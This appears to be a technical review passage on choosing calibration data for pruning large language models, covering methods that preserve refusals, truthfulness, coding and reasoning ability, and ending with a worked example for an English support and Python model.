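In one setting, the pruned model kept the top 50% of weights by utility. In the chosen heads, HSR then restored weights that were outside the top 50% but within the top 70% by utility, and also in the top 35% by safety. The 70% cutoff excludes weights that would add little to the model's general ability.

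These results are for Wanda at 50% sparsity. Li and colleagues report the share of unsafe answers instead of refusal rates. The utility score comes from BoolQ for the two text-only models and from two image-question tests for the others.

| Model | Unsafe answers, dense | Wanda | Wanda and HSR | Utility, Wanda | Utility, Wanda and HSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | 0% | 6% | 4% | 77.8 | 77.0 |
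| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 4% | 23% | 19% | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 67.4 | 65.5 |

HSR reduced unsafe answers in every model but usually recovered only 15% to 37% of the lost safety. It recovered all of the loss in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, where pruning had done little damage. The text-only results are weak evidence because HSR changed the outcome of only two of 100 requests in one test and four of 100 in the other.

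HSR adds very little to the pruned model's size. In the text-only models, it restored at most about 0.002% of the weights. The loss of utility varied, and Llama 3.2 Vision lost 1.9 points while its unsafe answers fell by 1.1.

It is unclear how much the careful selection of weights contributes. When Li and colleagues restored every removed weight in the chosen heads, Qwen2.5-VL gave 47 unsafe answers to 500 requests, compared with 45 under HSR. A Llama 3 version of LLaVA-NeXT gave 47 and 46, respectively. They interpret this as a sign that some weights harm safety, but a difference of one or two answers could easily be chance. They also didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests.

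In Qwen2.5-VL, the choice of pruning method made a larger difference than HSR did. With the same utility set, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests after pruning with SparseGPT, compared with 14.5% after pruning with Wanda. SparseGPT's heavier dependence on its calibration text therefore doesn't always lead to a larger loss of refusal.

### Protecting channels while the model runs

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) introduces Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which selects what to remove for each new batch of prompts. Beforehand, AAPP records how strongly each input channel of a layer responds to general C4 text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. When a batch arrives, it runs a small part of the batch a few layers ahead and compares the resulting activations with these records.

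If the new activations look more like those for harmful prompts, AAPP first keeps the channels that respond most strongly to harmful prompts, then fills the remaining places using its ordinary importance score. With 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, for example, it keeps 700, including 300 reserved for safety. Otherwise, it chooses all 700 by the ordinary score.

The published formula for this decision seems to be reversed. It protects the safety channels when the new activations are farther from the harmful record than from the other one. Unless the code differs from the formula, AAPP would protect those channels mainly on harmless prompts.

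At 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time with AAPP, 38% with the older method it builds on (Probe Pruning) and 32% with random pruning. The "50%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain over Probe Pruning, which corresponds to 19 percentage points. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain was 13%. Patel and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B. They report two gains for Llama, and the second, 37%, is probably the Qwen result.

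They also measured how often each pruned model matched the unpruned one in refusing or answering. For Llama, agreement rose from 62% with Probe Pruning to 74% with AAPP, according to their table, although the text gives the first figure as 57.5%. For Qwen, it rose from 82% to 86%. This measure should penalise new refusals of harmless prompts as well as missed refusals, but they don't report needless refusals separately.

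AAPP keeps as many channels as Probe Pruning does, so the model does about the same amount of computation. However, the whole model has to stay in memory because different prompts need different channels. Patel and colleagues did not test general knowledge or mathematics, so it is unknown whether reserving channels for safety makes the model worse at either.

### Internal signals of truth

A model's activations can show whether a statement it reads is true, even if its output would not. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, studied how pruning affects this signal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple true and false statements on six topics, such as city locations and chemical element symbols, along with negated versions. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each statement and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements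 from false ones. They always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training data.

Fu and colleagues then pruned the model to 50% sparsity and trained new probes on its activations. They calibrated the pruning on either 128 C4 sequences or a mix of 64 C4 sequences and 64 based on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They used GPT-4o to expand TruthfulQA's questions and correct answers into longer passages in the style of C4.

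The table shows the accuracy of a standard logistic regression probe and of a probe designed to handle negation, followed by two scores on TruthfulQA. TPLO, the remedy Fu and colleagues propose, builds on OWL's layer-by-layer sparsities.

| Pruning and calibration text | Standard probe | Negation-aware probe | Best answer chosen | Truthful written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 90.1% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 60.1% |
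| Wanda, C4 | 77.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 55.1% |
| Wanda, C4 and TruthfulQA | 78.4% | 85.6% | 30.2% | 56.4% |
| OWL, C4 | 79.9% | 87.8% | 29.0% | 55.0% |
| OWL, C4 and TruthfulQA | 79.4% | 87.5% | 30.1% | 56.1% |
| TPLO, C4 | 80.8% | 87.9% | 29.5% | 57.0% |
| TPLO, C4 and TruthfulQA | 80.2% | 88.7% | 30.8% | 57.9% |

Wanda lowered the standard probe's accuracy by 12 points and the negation-aware probe's by 8. The signal became weaker or harder to read, but most of it survived. Lighter pruning may do much less harm to truthfulness. When Hasan and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-2 Chat's attention weights, its TruthfulQA score barely changed, from 45.57 to 45.84.

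Adding TruthfulQA material to C4 did not reliably improve the probes' accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried four kinds of probe under Wanda, and accuracy rose slightly with two and fell slightly with the other two. They suggest that the weights Wanda keeps mainly reflect the syntax of the calibration text rather than its truthfulness.

The added material improved both TruthfulQA scores by about one point under all three pruning methods. That is roughly 7 to 11 of the 817 questions, and the calibration text came from the test questions themselves. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so it can't store new answers, but it may have kept weights that suit those questions. Calibrating on half of TruthfulQA and testing on the other half would show whether the gain transfers. Under Wanda, the added material also lowered scores on all six general tasks, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

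### Pruning some layers less

TPLO, short for Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers, varies how many weights it removes from each layer. Fu and colleagues measured how well each layer separates true from false statements by dividing the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. The separation was clearest in layers 10 to 15. Removing fewer weights from such layers and more from the others slightly lowered the standard probe's accuracy, from 77.8% to 77.5%. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of important weights in the early layers.

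TPLO therefore takes the sparsities for the first ten layers from OWL, which removes less from layers with many unusually high Wanda scores. It bases the remaining sparsities on how well each layer separates true from false, then shifts all of them to keep the average at 50%. The model is no larger than with Wanda, and its perplexity is almost the same, at 11.91 compared with 11.97.

Much of the improvement comes from OWL. With C4 as calibration text, OWL raised the negation-aware probe's accuracy by 2.2 points over Wanda, and TPLO added only another 0.1. On Llama-2 13B, TPLO scored 87.2%, below both Wanda (87.6%) and OWL (88.4%). Adding the TruthfulQA material raised TPLO's score on that model to 88.5%, but OWL reached 88.9% with the same text.

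## Ways to build a better calibration set

Anyone who adds refusals or TruthfulQA passages to C4 has to guess which behaviour pruning will damage. Some more systematic methods generate calibration text with the model itself, others select samples from existing collections, and a few change the pruning score so that it depends less on any one set of texts.

### Text the model writes itself

A language model learns to predict its training text, so text sampled from the model should resemble that training text, even if the developer never released it.

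In *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, Shin and colleagues used text generated by the model itself to reduce the overfitting they had found in LLaMA-7B. Their C4 sample was small and may not have represented the model's training data. Self-generated text could help with both problems, since the model can generate as much as needed. The error on Wikipedia text and the perplexity both fell as they used more of it. More C4 text might have had the same effect, so this is weak evidence that the model's own text is better than web text. Adjusting the weights on more text also took more computation, and some of the generated passages were far from plain English.

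Williams and colleagues used text generated by the model itself instead of web text, a method they call self-calibration. The model received only the marker that opens every text and sampled tokens until it ended the text or reached 2,048 tokens. If a text was too short, they added another to it. For multilingual models, they restricted the first token to common English words because their tests were in English.

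A setting called temperature controls how varied the text is. If u_i is the model's raw score for token i and t is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

P_i = exp(u_i / t) / Σ exp(u_j / t).

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. Williams and colleagues changed the temperature over the first ten tokens so that the openings could vary more than the rest. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 came within half a point of the best setting, so the method needs little tuning.

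These are their average accuracies on ten English benchmarks after pruning in the 2:4 pattern:

| Model | Dense | SparseGPT, C4 | SparseGPT, own text | Wanda, C4 | Wanda, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Phi-2 | 65.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% | 50.4% | 51.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 53.7% | 53.5% |
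| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 49.1% |

Calibrating on self-generated text instead of C4 gives an average gain of only 0.3 points with SparseGPT and 0.4 with Wanda. Phi-2 gained most. Its training data included a lot of text written by another language model, so web pages are probably a poor substitute for it. Under SparseGPT, 16 sequences generated by Phi-2 gave 54.5%, slightly more than 128 sequences from C4.

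Ji and colleagues add a short prefix and a filter:

1. Take the first few tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages.
2. Let the model continue each one, sampling from its likeliest tokens and penalising repetition.
3. Measure the dense model's perplexity on every result and discard the fifth with the highest values.
4. Draw the calibration set from the rest.

Prefixes of one to four tokens worked best. Longer ones lowered accuracy, presumably because the result stayed closer to Wikipedia, the worst of their four sources. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks at 60% sparsity:

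| Model and pruning method | Wikipedia | C4 | DCLM's training data | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-7B, Wanda | 62.12% | 63.88% | 64.37% | 64.71% |
| DCLM-7B, DSnoT | 61.09% | 62.60% | 63.13% | 63.77% |
| DCLM-7B, OWL | 61.40% | 62.51% | 62.91% | 63.61% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Wanda | 54.26% | 54.68% | 55.07% | 55.32% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DSnoT | 53.62% | 54.05% | 54.35% | 54.54% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, OWL | 56.54% | 57.02% | 57.46% | 57.37% |

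The largest gain is 2.68 points over Wikipedia, with DSnoT on DCLM-7B. Over C4, which most people would otherwise use, the gain is 0.8 to 1.2 points for DCLM-7B and 0.3 to 0.6 for LLaMA-2-7B. The filter adds little, since with Wanda on DCLM-7B the model already scored 64.49% with unfiltered text.

DCLM-7B did better with its own text than with its real training data, so similarity to the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Ji and colleagues suggest that training data contains patterns the model never learned well, and that calibrating on those patterns leads to wrong estimates of which weights matter.

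Their evidence that the generated text resembles training data is also weak. They used Min-K%++, a score for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, which is higher when the model gives each token a high probability compared with the alternatives. But they sampled the text at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, so the text would score high whether or not it resembled the training data. DCLM's data is public, so measuring shared phrases, as they did for C4, would be a better test.

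Neither study measured code or open-ended mathematics. Xu and colleagues did, and found that self-calibration preserved much more coding ability than C4. Under SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 26% of its coding ability when calibrated on its own text and less than 1% with C4. The model was probably trained on a lot of code and generates some without a prompt. Its own text still preserved only half as much coding ability as the equal mixture of subjects.

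Generating the text takes little time. Ji and colleagues' method took about two and a half minutes on LLaMA3-8B when He and colleagues measured it. The main weakness is that unprompted text mostly covers what was common in training. If a language makes up 0.17% of the training data, as Lithuanian does in one web crawl, only about one sequence in 600 would be in that language. A chat model writing without a prompt will also rarely produce a dangerous request followed by a refusal.

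### Worked solutions for reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and web pages almost never contain text like this. Xiang and colleagues used a reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to write 16 answers to each training problem in two mathematics datasets. They discarded answers that were repetitive, lacked reasoning or ignored the required format, then kept the first correct answer that remained for each problem. Their calibration set had 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the usual length.

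These are results for SparseGPT at 50% sparsity. The last column also includes GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Calibration text | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 92.3% | 43.8% | 40.8% | 65.2% |
| C4 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 26.6% | 50.9% |
| Solutions supplied with the datasets | 86.7% | 31.3% | 24.4% | 55.9% |
| Own solutions, thinking removed | 84.9% | 31.3% | 25.6% | 55.7% |
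| Own solutions | 89.0% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 60.1% |
| Own solutions, selected | 89.9% | 39.2% | 38.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-14B's solutions, selected | 87.9% | 35.8% | 28.7% | 58.3% |

Calibrating on the model's own solutions gave better results than calibrating on either C4 or the supplied solutions on all five tests. It also raised the science score on GPQA by about ten points over the supplied solutions, even though every calibration problem was about mathematics. Removing the thinking from the model's solutions eliminated the whole advantage. Solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, did not work as well, so the model's own text seems to help because it matches how the model being pruned reasons.

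Whether the answers were correct mattered less. On the three hardest tests, calibrating on the model's first correct answers averaged 41.3%, and calibrating on its first wrong ones averaged 40.6%. SparseGPT uses the solutions to measure activations, not to train the model on them, and a failed attempt may activate much the same weights as a successful one.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. Xiang and colleagues called a problem easy if the model always solved it and hard if it succeeded at most half the time. Easy problems gave a mean of 58.3%, medium ones 59.9% and hard ones 61.8%. The hard solutions averaged 7,375 tokens, more than three times the length of the easy ones. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because choosing the longest correct answer to each problem gave worse results than choosing the one of median length.

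They combined these findings in a selection rule. It drops every problem that the model solves more than 75% of the time, removes wrong and low-quality answers to the rest, and keeps the answer of median length. This added 1.9 points to the mean score. Chance could account for roughly a point of that, because the tests had only 60 AIME problems and 198 GPQA questions, each answered four times. But the selected set also led to higher average scores than the unselected one for the two other models they tested, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 72.4% with the selected set and 70.7% with the unselected one.

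Sequence length mattered less than the style of the text. Cutting the selected solutions to 512 tokens, which would usually leave only the problem and the start of the thinking, still gave 60.0%, compared with 62.5% at the best length of about 8,000 tokens.

Better calibration text can also make a pruned reasoning model faster. On hard problems, the pruned models wrote longer answers than the dense model, and the model calibrated on C4 wrote much longer answers than the one calibrated on selected solutions. A model that needs many more tokens to reach an answer may lose the time pruning saved.

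Writing 16 answers to each problem is slow. At about 4,000 tokens per answer, 128 problems would take about 8 million tokens, more than 30 times the size of a standard calibration set. The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check, so it suits mathematics and code but would be harder to apply to customer support or refusals.

### Selecting samples by their activations

COLA, the method of He and colleagues, selects existing texts that produce different activations in the dense model. It first chooses source collections that suit the intended use. It then removes short passages and rewrites some of the others as questions and answers with explicit reasoning. Finally, it runs every candidate through the dense model and combines its activations from all layers into one long list, a_i. A random matrix R shrinks this list to d = 64 numbers:

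a′_i = (1/√d) × R a_i

A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the shortened lists into 128 groups. From each group j, COLA keeps the sample nearest to the group's centre, μ_j:

x_j = the sample in group j with the smallest ‖a′_i − μ_j‖².

Clustering the pool into many groups by activation makes the calibration set varied, and taking the sample nearest each group's centre avoids outliers. If a pool holds 900 news articles and 100 recipes, a random draw of ten would contain about one recipe. Clustering would include more recipes if they produced several distinct patterns of activation.

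For general use, COLA selected calibration data from WikiText, C4 and SlimPajama. Under SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this data gave LLaMA3-8B a commonsense score of 44.23%, compared with 41.85% for random WikiText, 42.67% for random C4 and 43.61% for Ji and colleagues' self-generated text. The gains in mathematics and code were less than one point, even over WikiText. COLA also changed the mixture of sources and the format of the text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clustering contributed.

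Choosing the right subject mattered about three times as much as selecting samples within it. These are LLaMA3-8B's scores when the calibration text came from a mathematics dataset (MathQA) or a code dataset (CodeQA):

| Calibration text | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| C4, random | 19.64% | 15.88% |
| Matching subject, random | 23.56% | 19.28% |
| Matching subject, self-generated | 24.18% | 19.75% |
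| Matching subject, COLA | 25.07% | 20.42% |

The published formula for choosing source collections appears to contain an error. It adds a term for similarity of meaning to a term for the difference in token frequencies between the source and the intended use, then picks the source with the highest total. This would favour sources whose token frequencies differ more from those of the intended use.

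He et al. also tested a more practical way to choose calibration sources. They pruned the model with 32 samples from each candidate source and ran one benchmark per ability. The results correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the full evaluation, and using them in COLA changed its final scores by at most about 0.2 points. Anyone who can run a few small tests can therefore compare sources directly, without a similarity formula.

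COLA reportedly takes about six minutes for LLaMA3-8B. The time grows with the number of candidates and model size, because every candidate has to pass through the model.

### Selecting for varied words

*Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZipCal, which chooses calibration texts by their vocabulary, without running the model. It lists the distinct words or word pieces in every candidate text, then repeatedly adds the text with the most words that the set doesn't yet contain. If the set already includes "the", "account", "is" and "open", the sentence "the account is closed" adds one word and "reset your router" adds three, so ZipCal picks the second. The reasoning is that in any language a few words make up most of the text and most words are rare, so a random sample misses many rare words and the activations that go with them.

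A version for several subjects first selects a pool of texts from each collection in this way. It then converts each text to a list of numbers representing its meaning and repeatedly adds to the calibration set the text farthest from those already chosen.

ZipCal took 10.7 seconds on average to select calibration data, while COLA took 41 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B and 47 minutes for Gemma 2 9B, so ZipCal was about 240 times as fast. The ZipCal paper's abstract says the slower method relies on perplexity, but these timings are for COLA, which uses activations. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a larger dataset, COLA took more than three hours and ZipCal took nine seconds. The same ZipCal selection can also be used for any number of models.

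The accuracy results are less impressive. After Wanda removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model averaged 62.20% on 11 tests with ZipCal and 61.51% with random sampling. In a separate comparison, ZipCal scored 62.94% and COLA 62.47%. Removing so few weights hardly harms a model, and Gemma 2 9B even scored slightly higher after pruning, so a better calibration set can help only a little in these tests.

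The version for several subjects seems to do better on Llama, scoring 64.48% compared with 62.47% for COLA, but most of that lead comes from one result that is probably an error. On MMLU without its mathematics questions, Monaco and colleagues report 76.37% for the pruned model, although the dense model scored 62.28% and every other version pruned with Wanda scored between 61% and 63%. Without that test, the lead falls from 2.0 to 0.8 points.

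They also tested 2SSP, a structured method that did far more damage at the same sparsity and lowered Llama's average from 63% to 46%. With 2SSP, ZipCal for several subjects and COLA differed by only 0.03 points.

ZipCal tends to select longer texts because they contain more words. When Monaco and colleagues cut every candidate text to 64 tokens, ZipCal fell 2.9 points behind COLA with Wanda pruning but led by 2.5 points with 2SSP pruning. Length therefore explains some of ZipCal's results.

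Varied vocabulary alone doesn't make good calibration text. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, random tokens covered 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and C4 covered only 18%, but accuracy after SparseGPT pruning was 7.5 points lower with the random tokens. Text generated by the models themselves was less varied than C4 and did about as well. Within ordinary text, selecting for variety may still help avoid near-duplicates, and it takes almost no extra work.

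### Separate pools for each ability

Clustering and word counts can only select text that is already in a collection, so they cannot supply code if the collection contains none. Xu and colleagues designed IGSP (Information-Guided Self-Calibration for Pruning) for cases where suitable datasets are not available. It starts from a list of abilities and has the model write text for each one.

For mathematics, IGSP prompts the model to write school word problems with solutions. It keeps a problem only if the dense model's perplexity on the text is between 2 and 4, a range taken from existing mathematics datasets. It then repeatedly picks the remaining problem with the most four-word phrases not yet in the set, until the set has 32 sequences. It does the same for general text, commonsense questions and code, each with its own perplexity range, and combines the four groups into one set of 128.

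These are retention figures under SparseGPT at 60% sparsity:

| Calibration text | LLaMA-3.1-8B: code | Mathematics | Mean of four groups | Qwen2.5-7B: mean of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% | 50.1% |
| Self-calibration | 26.4% | 19.0% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
| Self-generated and filtered | 19.0% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 64.9% |
| IGSP | 47.3% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| Equal mixture of real datasets | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% | 74.0% |

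IGSP used no outside text in its calibration set and did about as well as the equal mixture. Compared with calibration on C4, it lowered general ability scores by 4.7 points for LLaMA and 4.5 points for Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. These are the mean retention figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B in the same setting:

| Version of IGSP | Mean retention |
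|---|---|
| Full method | 57.08% |
| Without low repetition | 51.47% |
| Without perplexity ranges | 50.35% |
| Separate pools, random selection | 49.20% |
| Without separate pools | 44.80% |

Removing the separate pools reduced performance the most. Random selection from separate pools beat self-calibration by 2.5 points, and selecting by perplexity and repetition added another 7.9. This is stronger evidence that perplexity and repetition matter than the correlations across 15 sources, because here the researchers changed the text and pruned again.

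IGSP's benefit depends on heavy pruning with SparseGPT. At 30% and 40% sparsity, calibrating on the MetaMath dataset alone preserved more of LLaMA's abilities than IGSP did. Under Wanda at 60% sparsity, IGSP led self-calibration by only 1.9 points on LLaMA, but by 5.6 on Qwen.

IGSP's main weakness is that someone has to list the abilities to protect. Xu and colleagues used the same four groups to build the calibration set and to test it, and a request for school word problems with solutions nearly describes GSM8K. On Qwen, IGSP also beat the equal mixture on benchmarks not used to build the set, but those benchmarks covered the same four abilities. An ability missing from the list, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering in Arabic, gets no text of its own.

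### Scores that depend less on one set

Another approach changes how the pruning method uses the text. Liu, Saxena and colleagues built GPrune-LLM, a structured method, after finding that many neurons change rank between two English sources. It scores every neuron on both texts, measures how far its rank moves, and groups neurons of similar stability. It then compares neurons only within their group, so a neuron that scores high on only one text can't displace one that is moderately useful on both. The method mainly requires an extra calibration text and another pass through the model.

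The gain over the strongest competing method was only about one point. Removing more of the unstable neurons makes sense if their high scores were accidents of the sample. But a neuron that matters mainly for code would also look unstable if one text contained code and the other didn't, and it could look stable and unimportant if neither did.

M-Wanda, the multilingual version of Wanda, instead treats sensitivity to the text as a reason to keep a part rather than remove it. It raises the score of inputs whose activations differ between languages, on the assumption that they carry something specific to a language. The right choice probably depends on whether the difference comes from noise or from a skill the user needs, which a stability score alone can't determine.

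AIMER needs no calibration data because it ranks experts from their weights alone, but a calibration set that covers the intended task usually works better. Debias-SparseGPT adds a term for one known contrast, between sentences that name different groups. With either method, the user still has to check which abilities survived.

### A worked choice for English support and Python

The following example is based on this evidence, but nobody has tested it as a recipe. Suppose a company wants to prune an 8-billion-parameter chat model that will answer customers in English and help staff write Python.

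The amount of pruning matters more than any method of choosing calibration text. When pruned using SparseGPT and the equal mixture, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 97.9% of its measured abilities at 30% sparsity, 91.3% at 40%, 79.3% at 50% and 58.8% at 60%. The company should therefore remove no more than its memory or speed target requires. SparseGPT is a reasonable first choice because it preserved more coding ability than Wanda when the calibration set included code.

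The usual total of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens could be divided like this:

| Pool | Sequences | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| English support conversations | 40 | Understanding customers and answering in the right style |
| Python tasks with solutions and explanations | 40 | Writing and explaining code |
| General English web text | 32 | General knowledge and ordinary language |
| Harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests that sound dangerous with helpful answers | 16 | Refusing when necessary, and only then |

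These shares are a judgement. Under SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 52% of its coding ability with Xu and colleagues' equal mixture, which has 32 sequences of code, and 60% with a mixture that contained more code. Forty sequences of code should therefore provide most of the benefit. The evidence for the refusal pool is weaker, since calibrating on refusals helped mainly against adversarial requests and no one has tested a pool this small. The set has no mathematics because the company doesn't need it. If support staff also calculate refunds or bills, mathematics should get its own pool.

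Past support conversations, with personal details removed, are the obvious source for the first pool. If there are too few, the dense model can write answers to typical customer questions. The Python pool needs examples that don't appear in the evaluation tests. For a reasoning model, both pools should contain the model's own answers, including its thinking, preferably in longer sequences. Unit tests can check the Python answers. Each sequence should hold several examples and no padding, because padding damaged Wanda's results in earlier tests.

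Pruning a model once with each of five random draws from these pools, and once with each of five sets of the same size from C4 for comparison, gives ten pruned models. SparseGPT needs about four hours for a model with 175 billion weights, so each of these runs should take minutes. In Williams and colleagues' pruning experiments, the average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points between draws, so the mean of five draws would be accurate to about 0.4 points. Single benchmarks vary more, so a difference of one or two points on one of them would not be a good reason to prefer either source.

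Each behaviour needs its own test, with the dense model tested in the same way:

| Behaviour | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Python | HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and new tasks from the company's own work | Programs that pass their tests |
| Support | Several hundred new customer questions with written answers | Correct facts, and answers that finish properly |
| General knowledge | TriviaQA, without answer options | Lost facts that multiple choice could hide |
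| Refusal | Harmful requests, with and without adversarial wording | New unsafe answers |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest | Customers turned away without reason |
| Equal treatment | BBQ, and the same support questions with different names and dialects | Answers that change with the customer |

WikiText perplexity is useful only for spotting a model that has broken down completely. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.6 points. Testing on the company's own tasks would make the Python result more reliable.

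The company should set a minimum retention for each behaviour before it sees the results, so that it doesn't miss a failure because the average is good. It should also choose among the ten models using half of the questions and measure the winner on the other half, because the best of ten will have scored well partly by luck. If a behaviour falls just below its minimum, adding more text from that behaviour's pool may fix it. If code or refusal has mostly disappeared, lowering the sparsity by ten points is likely to help more than any further selection of texts.
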